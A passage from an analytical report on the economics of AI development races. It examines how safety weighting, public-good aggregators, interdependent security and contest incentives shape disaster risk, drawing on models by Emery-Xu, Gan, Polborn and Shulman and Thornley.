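| Loser's average safety | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Overall safety | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Disaster risk | 52% | 64% | 76% |

The first 12 percentage points come from a change in composition, before either state changes its behaviour. The loser is usually the weaker state, weaker states are less careful, and their carelessness now counts. The other 12 points are the public-good effect, which occurs because both states reduce their effort. The equal split depends on the order in which we make these changes. If we change the states' choices first and the weights afterwards, the public-good effect accounts for 16 points and the change in composition for 8.

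In this special case, the disaster risk is 1 − γμ/3 for any γ, so it rises steadily as the loser's safety counts for more. When capabilities were unknown, both states chose the same safety level, so it didn't matter whose safety counted.

### The selection effect

When enmity is below 1, a weak state that expects to lose has a reason to be careful, because it places some value on making the rival's victory less dangerous. In the base version, its precautions were worthless if it lost. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states of "moderately high" capability now take the most risk, instead of the weakest states. They win more often than the weakest states do, which adds to the danger. In the journal article, this is called the selection effect.

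The selection effect is easy to confuse with the change in composition, partly because the term has been used for both. The introduction to the draft by Emery and colleagues uses it for the fact that losers tend to be weak and careless, and the journal article returns to that meaning when it discusses public information. Here, the selection effect means only the change in which states take the most risk.

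The formula in Proposition 7 is not reliable on this point. It assumes that safety starts from zero at the lowest capability where the formula applies. Emery and colleagues admit in a footnote that this can't be an equilibrium, because a state in that position would gain by choosing more safety, and leave the problem to future work. The assumption does no harm when η is 1, because a state that is certain to lose then gains nothing from safety, but it matters a great deal at lower levels of enmity.

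If the better performer always wins, the weakest state always loses. It gives up nothing by being careful, so it will choose full safety, and we can replace the assumption with that choice. When we solve the model from that starting point with η = 0.9, μ = 1.44 and γ = 0.5, safety falls steeply and then rises as capability increases. The weakest state chooses a safety level of 1, a state about a quarter of the way up the capability range chooses 0.26, and the strongest chooses 0.54, compared with 0.76 when only the winner's safety counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the riskiest states are no longer the weakest, and the model agrees, but it places the riskiest states lower in the range than they suggest, among the somewhat weak ones.

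In this example, as γ falls from 1 to 0.5, the winner's average safety falls from 0.51 to 0.41 and the loser's rises from 0.25 to 0.37. The disaster risk rises from 49 to 61 percent. If the states had kept their original choices, it would have risen to 62 percent. The strong states' cuts and the weak states' extra caution almost cancel out, so the risk rises because the loser's lower safety now counts.

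This qualifies a claim by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, that risk goes up because the moral hazard effect is stronger than the extra care taken by less capable competitors. At an enmity of 1, the public-good effect clearly raises the risk, because a loser has no reason to care about its rival's victory and no extra care offsets the effect. At 0.9, the risk still goes up, but mostly for a different reason. The public-good effect then shows up in what strong states do rather than in the average.

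The summary also argues that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable competitors, since they are the ones tempted to shirk. The draft instead emphasises how willing laggards are to cut corners. The example gives some support to both, because the strong states are the ones whose behaviour gets worse, but the loser is still less careful than the winner on average.

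According to the journal article, the whole weaker half of states would choose full safety if γ were below (1 − 2η)/(2 − η). This condition never holds in the range the article considers, because the expression is below 0.5 whenever there is any enmity, and the article considers no γ below 0.5.

### When both capabilities are public

If both states know that they are equally capable, the calculation for unknown capabilities needs only one change. In an even race, giving up ε of performance lowers the chance of winning by mε/4, so each state chooses

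s = 2[1 − η(1 − γ)]/(ηm),

up to a maximum of 1. The bracket is the same as before. At an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, safety falls from 0.22 to 0.12 as γ goes from 1 to 0.5. At a decisiveness of 5, it falls from 0.44 to 0.24. The public-good effect therefore removes almost half of the little safety that is left in a close race.

Safety can fall only so far in this way. When γ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.9, the formula for an even race no longer applies once m is above about 12. Safety would then be so low that either state would do better to take every precaution and let the other win, because its caution would at least make the rival's victory safer, which it could not do in the base version.

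No simple formula exists for states with different capabilities, so Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the game numerically, with enmity set to 0.9, μ set to 1.44, and γ varying from 0.5 to 1 at decisiveness levels of 5 and 10. In every case, the disaster risk rises as the loser's safety counts more. They give the same two reasons as before. The loser is usually the less careful state, and each state is tempted to leave safety to the other.

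According to the journal article's abstract, a larger role for the loser makes the race more dangerous "regardless of information". The evidence for this is strongest when capabilities are unknown, because the claim then follows directly from Proposition 6, except in races that are safe enough to stay at the ceiling. When capabilities are private, Proposition 7 gives a formula for what each state does, but the claim about overall risk rests on the case of extreme enmity and on simulations. When they are public, the claim rests on simulations alone, because the article proves a unique equilibrium only for races in which the loser's safety doesn't count. The direction of the result is plausible in all three cases, but the simulations cover only one level of enmity and two levels of decisiveness, so they can't rule out exceptions.

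Emery-Xu and colleagues also simulate different levels of enmity, with public capabilities, a μ of 0.72, and a γ of either 0.55 or 1. Even modest enmity can bring the disaster risk close to its maximum when the loser's safety counts for nearly as much as the winner's and the race is highly decisive. They describe this as an interaction because enmity does more harm when both conditions hold than when only one does.

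They report similar results for the other two information cases, but the formula for unknown capabilities supports only part of this. In that formula, a lower γ makes safety start to fall at a lower level of enmity, but it doesn't make safety fall any faster as enmity rises, because enmity and the safety weight appear in separate terms. With a μ of 0.72 and a decisiveness of 5, two states that know nothing about their capabilities remain perfectly safe up to an enmity of about 0.57 if only the winner's safety counts, but up to about 0.45 if γ is 0.55. Some moderately hostile states will therefore cut corners when either of them can cause a disaster, but not when only the winner can.

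## How separate safety efforts combine into one shared risk

The weighted average in the race model is one way to combine two states' precautions into a single disaster risk. It assumes that extra care by one state can make up for carelessness by the other, at a rate that depends on γ. This assumption is wrong for some dangers. If two states keep stocks of the same deadly virus, excellent security in one country does not protect a poorly secured stock in the other.

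Economists call this kind of rule an aggregator because it combines separate contributions into the single amount of a public good that everybody gets. In *Global Public Goods*, Buchholz and Sandler (2021) list the aggregator as one of four properties that affect whether countries will supply such a good. The others are the two conditions in the standard definition of a public good and how far the benefit spreads. Emery-Xu and colleagues took their rule, the weighted sum, from this literature.

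### Sums, weak links and best shots

Jack Hirshleifer compared three aggregators in 1983, and *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined work, the rule is total effort. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link, and only the laziest builder's stretch matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the rule is best shot. A weighted sum is like total effort, except that some builders' work counts for more.

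Suppose two states aren't racing, and each values every unit of overall safety at 40. Providing s units costs a state 10s², so a little more safety at that level costs it 20s per unit. The table shows the outcome under each rule.

| Rule | Overall safety | What the states choose | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | s₁ + s₂ | 2 units each | 4 units each |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1 unit each | 2 units each |
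| Weakest link | the smaller of s₁ and s₂ | any equal amounts from 0 to 2 | 2 units each |
| Best shot | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 2 units from one, none from the other | 4 units from one, none from the other |

Under total effort, each unit of effort a state adds benefits it by 40 and its neighbour by 40. The state stops where 40 = 20s, at 2 units, but the best amount for the two together is 4 units, where 80 = 20s. With equal weights, one unit of effort raises overall safety by half a unit, so each state gains 20. The state then stops at 1 unit, and the best amount is 2. In both cases the state receives half of the benefit and provides half of the best amount.

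Under the weakest-link rule, if both states provide 1 unit, neither gains by providing more alone, because overall safety stays at 1. Neither gains by cutting back, since it would lose 40 per unit and save only 20. Any matching level up to 2 is therefore an equilibrium, and 2 is the best level for both together. Each state still keeps only half of the benefit of higher overall safety, but it bears only half of the cost, because the other state covers the other half by making the same improvement. The public-good effect disappears here because it depends on the benefit a state keeps relative to its cost. The danger is instead that both states could stay at a low level because each expects the other to stay there.

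Free riding is most visible under best shot. Once one state has provided 2 units, the other gets a benefit of 80 without contributing and has no reason to duplicate the work. The provider gets the same benefit but spends 40 to produce it. Each state would therefore rather wait for the other to act, and if both wait, the work doesn't get done.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that people free ride least under weakest link and most under best shot. Their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed it. However, the participants moved in sequence. Varian shows that this makes the weakest-link case easier, because a state that moves first knows the other will match its precautions up to the level the other is willing to provide. The first state has no reason to choose a lower level, so only the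 best equilibrium remains. Two states that can't see each other's precautions can't count on being matched.

### When the states differ

Now suppose that safety costs the second state twice as much, so it will provide no more than 1 unit even if its neighbour is perfectly careful. Under weakest link, the first state would be willing to provide 2 units, but it also stops at 1 because any more would be useless. The best common level is 1.33 units, where the combined benefit of another unit, 80, equals its combined cost. Some underinvestment therefore returns when the states are unequal. Varian shows that, in general, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit for everybody. Adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable because it becomes more likely that at least one finds safety very expensive.

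Under total effort, the participant with the highest ratio matters most. Varian assumes each unit of effort costs the same and brings less benefit than the last, which makes free riding more extreme than in the table. Suppose one state would want 5 units if it were alone and the other would want 3. If the second state provides 3, the first will add 2, and the second can then cut back and let the first make up the difference. In the only equilibrium, the first state provides all 5 units and the second provides none. This may also be inefficient, because a state with a great deal to lose may end up doing work that its neighbour could have done at lower cost.

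Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and concludes that the state with the highest ratio will provide the good, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose that safety costs the second state one and a half times as much as it costs the first. If the second has already provided the 1.33 units that it would want alone, the first gets a benefit of about 53 without doing anything. To get better protection, the first would have to provide the full amount itself, whereas under total effort it could add just the missing amount. Providing the full amount would leave it with a net 40, so it accepts the worse protection.

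We can also apply the weakest-link rule to the race model with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, in which neither state knows any capabilities and the better performer always wins. If one state cuts its safety by ε below a common level s, overall safety falls by ε whoever wins, which lowers the state's expected payoff by ε(2 − η)/2. Its better chance of winning raises that payoff by ηsε/μ. The state therefore doesn't gain from the cut as long as s is at most μ(2 − η)/(2η), which is 0.88 in this race. Any common level from 0 to 0.88 is an equilibrium, so rivals who expected the worst of each other could take no precautions at all. Rivals who trusted each other to hold safety at 0.88 would be much safer than under the equally weighted sum, where the states chose 0.44. The contest effect would account for the remaining gap between 0.88 and full safety.

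### When a neighbour's accident can harm a careful state

Under all these rules, one accident harms everybody. In other cases, each participant can suffer its own disaster, and a neighbour's negligence adds to that risk. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies the incentive to protect oneself against such a risk. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens all the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag from another airline. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Someone had checked it in at Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

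Kunreuther and Heal give an example with two airlines and deliberately large numbers. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. Losing a plane costs 1,000, and screening costs 185.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
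| Expected cost with screening | 185 | 285 |
| Expected cost without screening | 200 | 280 |
| Benefit of screening before its cost | 200 | 180 |

Screening is worth less when the other airline is careless because a plane can only be destroyed once. In a tenth of cases, a bag from the other airline would destroy the plane anyway, so screening brings only nine tenths of its usual benefit, or 180, which is just below its cost. Either both airlines screen or neither does, and each is 95 worse off if neither does.

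An airline that expects its neighbour to screen will want to screen too, unlike Bob and Sally, who each did best by refusing to pay for the radio station whatever the other did. When screening costs more than 180 and less than 200, either both airlines will screen or neither will. If it cost 210, neither would ever screen, although both would be better off if both did.

One participant's neglect can do much wider damage in a computer network than in aviation, because a virus can infect every machine, while a bomb destroys only one plane. With the same probabilities and loss, an owner would pay up to 200 to protect a computer if all the others were secure. By the formula in *Interdependent Security*, protection is worth 77 with nine unprotected machines on the network and only about 1 with 49, because the owner is then almost certain to suffer the loss anyway.

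Protection by a few can also lead everyone else to invest in it. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) look for the smallest group whose change of behaviour would make everyone else follow, and show that changing this group's behaviour is also the cheapest way to reach the better outcome. In a network of ten computers where protection costs 100, three protected machines are enough. Each of the remaining owners then faces six other unprotected machines, which makes protection worth 106. Each further purchase gives those still unprotected even more reason to buy it.

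Neglect doesn't always spread. Kunreuther and Heal point out that when people can catch a disease only from each other, each vaccination reduces everyone else's need for the vaccine, so the last few people will free-ride. Similarly, one state's carelessness makes others careless if its accidents would make their precautions useless, but not if its accidents would make those precautions more necessary.

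### Laboratories, reactors and AI systems

Real technologies rarely fit one rule exactly. A pandemic can start in any laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, so the chance of avoiding one is the chance that no laboratory lets a pathogen out. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a rate of about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work in American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment. An infected worker may not start an outbreak, but each additional laboratory adds to the risk of one.

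Suppose that one state's laboratories had a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic in a given year and another's had a 1 percent chance. The combined risk would be 10.9 percent. If the careful state eliminated its risk, the total would fall only to 10 percent, but if the careless state halved its risk, the total would fall to about 6 percent. When laboratories differ this much, the combined risk depends mostly on the least careful ones, which makes it close to a weakest-link problem. The risk behaves more like a sum when laboratories are equally careful, because each one's precautions then matter equally. The careful state's precautions also reduce the combined risk by a tenth less than they would if the other state posed no danger, because in one year out of ten the other state would start a pandemic anyway.

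Nuclear reactors are less of a shared problem. A meltdown does most of its physical damage nearby, so each country's safety depends mainly on its own reactors and less on its neighbours'. A government that cares about its citizens therefore keeps much of the benefit of regulating its own plants. This may help explain why nuclear safety began with national rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania first led to improvements within the United States and only later contributed to international standards.

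Loss of public trust can spread the harm from a nuclear accident further than radiation does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power and argues that one serious accident could turn the public against every AI company, including the careful ones. All of them would gain from preventing it, but a purely self-interested company would leave prevention to the others. This is the same interdependent security problem as in the luggage example, except that the shared risk is to reputation.

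For AI systems, the rule depends on what might go wrong. If the main danger is that developers lose control of the most capable system, the leader's precautions matter most, which corresponds to a weighted sum with γ close to 1. Deliberate misuse is closer to the weakest-link case, because a criminal can pick whichever sufficiently capable system has the poorest safeguards. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, and note that users can tamper with these downloadable models. If so, a leading company that blocks a dangerous use of its own model may delay that use by only about 3 to 12 months. The delay still helps if others use it to repair vulnerable software or screen the orders an attacker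 would need to place, but the company can't make the protection permanent by itself.

### Methods that others can copy

So far, a state's safety effort has meant making its own systems safer. A state can also pay for research into making AI systems safe in general, and states' efforts combine differently in the two cases. Once one laboratory has found and published a reliable way to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour, nobody needs to discover it again. The research is therefore a best-shot good, and states will be tempted to wait for somebody else to pay for it. But every developer has to run the test on its own systems and delay any release that fails. If one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster, using the method is a weakest-link problem, however good the method is.

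Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science of preventing sexual abuse images comparatively mature. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, low adoption, and safeguards that users can easily strip out of a model.

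Casper and colleagues also expect that states and companies can share much safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This is more plausible for some research than for others. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes a system safer also makes it more powerful. Incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content can be kept fairly separate from capability. But making a system more reliable also makes it more useful, and a better understanding of how a model works can help its developer build a stronger one. A state may keep such research secret to protect its lead. This stops others from free-riding on the research, but it also leaves them with worse safety methods, and a rival's accident could harm the secretive state too.

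### Who is responsible for a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's three rules to AI policy. They compare common safety standards to total effort, because many countries must take part and developers might otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. They treat basic monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI as the weakest-link case. For best shot, they suggest concentrating resources on a few hard technical problems, such as mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended, and then sharing the solutions.

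They also worry about calling safety a "global public good". The few companies and states that build the most advanced systems have a clear responsibility to make them safe, and they may find it easier to avoid that responsibility if safety becomes everybody's task. Companies might also invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give away the results. Poorer countries could face restrictions to deal with a danger they did little to create, an objection that developing countries also raised in climate negotiations.

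*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats the security of a network of interacting AI agents from many developers as a public good. Where the weakest link determines that security, compliance by the largest companies isn't enough, so regulators can't rely on the usual strategy of concentrating on the most influential firms.

These two concerns are compatible, because calling safety a public good describes who benefits from it, not who has to provide it. Everyone would benefit if the most capable AI system stayed under control, but only its developer can test it before release, so the responsibility falls on that developer just as it would if nobody else benefited. By contrast, a network of agents from thousands of companies needs precautions from all of them. Even then, the largest companies can't excuse their own carelessness by pointing to a less careful company, because they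 could become the least careful themselves.

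## How much is due to shared harm and how much to the prize

A developer in a race may neglect safety because other people would bear most of the harm, because it wants to win, or both. These cases look alike from the outside but call for different remedies. Making developers liable for the harm they cause to others would reduce the public-good effect by making an unsafe launch more costly, but the prize would remain as tempting as before. Making the winner share the prize would reduce the contest effect by making it less rewarding to be first, but each developer would still ignore most of the danger it creates for others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore treats liability and prize-sharing as complementary.

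The two effects also multiply each other. Suppose a developer keeps a third of the benefit of caution but all of the gain from speed. If the gain from speed rises by 1, the total benefit of caution must rise by 3 to offset it. A prize that would cause only mild haste in a developer who counted the whole danger can therefore cause a reckless race among developers who each count a third of it.

### What a month of delay is worth

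Gan calculates the size of both effects in a model of three identical AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. In this model, a company is careful by going more slowly, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

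A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. For example, twelve months at 1 percent each give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

If every lab finishes one month later, the cumulative hazard falls by V. With N labs, each causes 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone reduces it by only V/N. The lab compares that reduction with what it would lose by finishing a month later.

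Part of the cost is that the lab's profits arrive later. Gan assumes that this delay lowers their value by r = 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The rest is a lower chance of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership. Gan calculates this chance with the same logistic formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but uses finishing dates in place of performance. In the formula, the contest sensitivity κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds. The model also includes π, the prize's share of the industry's total value. The remaining value goes to the labs regardless of who wins.

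Gan sets κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A month's lead then raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 percent. The prize is worth one and a half times everything a lab expects to have at the end of the race, so this small improvement is worth 2.5 percent of the lab's stake. In general it is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts another month of delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

which is the same as

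V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side of the second line is the racing hurdle. With three labs it is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the hazard falls by the whole of V. The labs would accept a month of delay whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab needs 33 times as much safety for the same delay.

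Gan divides the 8.3 percent hurdle into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard that each lab doesn't count (the public-good effect), and 7.5 for the contest effect. However, part of the 7.5 comes from both effects together. A month's lead is worth only 2.5 percent to a lab, but it adds 7.5 to the hurdle because the lab counts just a third of the hazard. We can therefore also divide the hurdle into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the public-good effect alone, 2.5 for the contest effect alone, and 5 for the two in combination.

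### Removing one effect at a time

Gan also works out how the labs would behave without one of the effects. To remove the contest effect, Gan awards the prize by a lottery that ignores finishing dates. To remove the public-good effect, Gan has each lab count all of the hazard its own research adds. We calculated the length of the race in the "contest effect only" row from Gan's formula.

| Effects at work | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Disaster risk |
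|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest effect only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Public-good effect only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the disaster risk by 69 percentage points. If we remove the contest effect first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of that reduction. If we remove the public-good effect first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest effect afterwards lowers it by another 27 points, so the contest explains only 39 percent. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

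Neither order is the correct one, because the combined part of the hurdle needs both effects and disappears when either is removed. The average splits that part between them, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't measure what a particular policy would achieve. A government that could weaken only the contest would care about the 91 percent, though the 39 percent would be more relevant if it had already made labs liable for the harm to each other.

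Order didn't matter in the earlier example of a state that lost 10 for each unit of safety, because every unit brought the same benefit. It matters in Gan's model because each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less than the one before. Raising the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent shortens a very long and careful race, whereas raising it from 2.75 to 8.3 percent cuts a fairly slow race to 18 months.

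The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* resembles the "contest effect only" row, because players bore the risk of their own choices and still became less careful when they fell behind.

Gan's split also leaves out everyone except the labs. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it ignores the public's losses in a catastrophe, and a rule that counted them would be stricter. Suppose the public would lose ten times as much as the three labs together. By our calculation, a lab that counted all of these losses would accept a month of delay for a V of 0.25 percent, even while it competed for the prize. That is the same threshold as under the common rule, and it would lower the disaster risk to about 6 percent. This calculation ignores what the public might gain from having better AI sooner. Still, the contest looks like the main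 cause of the race partly because Gan counts only the harm that labs do to each other.

### Why the figures are not estimates

Nobody has measured how strongly AI labs respond to the prize. Gan assumes that they spend half of their computing power on capability and calculates that V would then be about 8.3 percent. Discounting and the uncounted hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan chooses κ so that the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5. The contest therefore accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle, whatever prize share Gan assumes. Gan acknowledges that this figure follows from the assumed speed, the number of labs and the discount rate.

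The method would also attribute to the contest any speed that came from other reasons to hurry. If labs raced because they thought AI was much safer than the model assumes, the fitted κ would be just as high. The calculation still supports the conclusion that, if AI were this dangerous and the labs knew it, impatience and indifference to each other's losses could not explain such a fast race.

The level of danger is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered the 75 percent risk and the 18-month race as judgements in a worked example. Gan repeats the analysis with a risk of 25 percent at full speed, a figure that another group of forecasters gave in 2022 for the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

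| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Disaster risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap explained by the contest if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap explained by the contest if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

When AI is less dangerous, a month of delay prevents less harm, so labs need less incentive to race at the same speed. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard still contribute 0.75 to the hurdle, which leaves only about 1 for the contest. The public-good effect then explains more than half of the gap on average. At a risk of about 12 percent, the contest's share reaches zero, because labs would race this fast even with no reward for finishing first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although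 those figures don't assume a full-speed race.

The split is less sensitive to some other assumptions. Doubling the length of the full-speed race to 36 months raises the average from 65 to 69 percent. But the total risk depends heavily on κ. If the contest were half as sensitive to finishing dates, the labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability and the disaster risk would be 49 percent. The labs choose their speed only once, so they can't react to each other as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

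### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In the main version of Gan's model, both effects grow with the number of labs. Each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Number of labs | Uncounted hazard (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Disaster risk |
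|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Every lab has its own computing power here, so a newcomer takes nothing from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which firms share a fixed pool of resources and each gets less as their number grows. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the pool, resources move from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

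A simple contest shows why this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If the firm becomes 1 percent faster, its chance rises by about half a percent with one equal rival, and by about nine tenths of a percent with nine. Most of this gain comes from lowering the rivals' chances, so the industry as a whole gets little. But each firm has a stronger reason to shift money towards speed as the number of rivals grows.

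Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

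Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and that a disaster costs every firm 100. If the disaster risk is 60 percent, the winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. A firm that lets an equally careless rival win can expect −60. Each firm would rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the same kind of race between only two competitors, but there the winner dominates and the loser gets almost nothing.

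When firms get more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are more. Limiting the supply of computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few competitors.

An earlier model by one of the same economists leads to the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that risk is highest with two competitors and that adding more makes them more careful. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the loosest restrictions alone determine the disaster risk. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what each developer would lose in a disaster, and being 1 percent stronger than a rival improves a developer's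 odds of winning by about a third. Polborn's formula then gives a disaster risk of 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three and 21 percent with ten, while a single developer would take no risk.

These are the safest outcomes that can last. As in the earlier weakest-link race, complete recklessness by everybody is an equilibrium as well.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how one developer's carelessness affects the total danger. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else raises the risk by the full amount, however many competitors there are. Its own loss in a disaster doesn't shrink either, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." A small advantage is also less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field. In Gan's main version, by contrast, a lab's contribution to the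 danger shrinks as others join, so it has less reason to hold back.

Neither assumption fits the arrival of a new competitor very well. A fourth lab would not make the first three less dangerous, although Gan's main version implies it would. A second dangerous project usually adds to the total risk, which Polborn's model rules out. Gan also tries a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same when others join. In that version, the contest puts the most pressure on each lab when there are three, but the total disaster risk keeps rising from one lab to five because a catastrophe can start in more places. This version seems the most realistic for AI, though a shortage of chips would add some of the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. More competitors probably make a race more dangerous overall, even if each becomes a little more careful.

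### From companies to states

The reasoning behind the racing hurdle applies to states as well as companies. A state that slows down also makes its rivals safer, but it alone bears the losses from its delay, and it gives up some of its chance of winning. The numbers are much harder to apply to states. For Gan, the prize is commercial leadership, and a lab that loses keeps a good deal of its value. A government may fear that it would lose its security or independence if a rival won. If we apply Gan's formula to two competitors and assume that the loser keeps nothing, the hurdle rises from 5 to 8 percent a month, even though the danger and κ stay the same.

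States also differ from each other, unlike the identical labs in Gan's company model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, assumes that the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. A leading state that races therefore also speeds up its rival, whereas the labs in the main version of the company model keep their findings to themselves. The paper assumes what each outcome is worth to the two countries and doesn't divide their race into a public-good effect and a contest effect, so it gives no figure for states comparable to the 65 percent.

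A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its own country, but no authority can impose one on governments. Domestic rules can also make the world less safe. In Gan's two-country calibration, some limits on the leading country's companies lower the risk from that country but raise the global risk. The limits slow the leading country late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability.

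Governments may count more of the harm than companies do. A company that considers only its own value ignores nearly everyone a global disaster would kill. If governments care about their own citizens, the US government counts about 4 percent of the world's people and the Chinese government about 17 percent. The public-good effect could therefore be weaker among states than among companies, while the contest effect could be stronger because states have more to fear from losing.

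## When a state's own stake is enough to make it careful

A government that counts only harm to its own citizens ignores most of the harm from a global catastrophe, but it would still lose its entire population if the catastrophe killed everyone. That loss alone may give it good reason to be careful, even if other countries receive most of the benefit.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for safety rules. They use published estimates of the dangers of AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a 1.85 percent chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next ten years. This gives the average American about a 1 percent risk of dying in one, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

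They then propose precautions that include prototype vaccines, better laboratory security, taking nuclear missiles off high alert and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion in total over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

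These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, in which case the benefits to Americans would be more than five times the cost.

### Some safety or enough safety

A state with a lot to lose will pay for some safety, but it may still spend much less than would be best for all countries together. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and costs $1 trillion. On their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would benefit.

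We can extend their example by supposing that other governments value a citizen's life at a fifth of the American figure on average, because most of those countries are poorer. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points is then worth about $3.1 trillion to them and $3.7 trillion to the world. Suppose also that four measures are available, each lowering the risk by 0.1 points.

| Cost of the measure | United States alone | All countries together |
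|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion | Worth buying | Worth buying |
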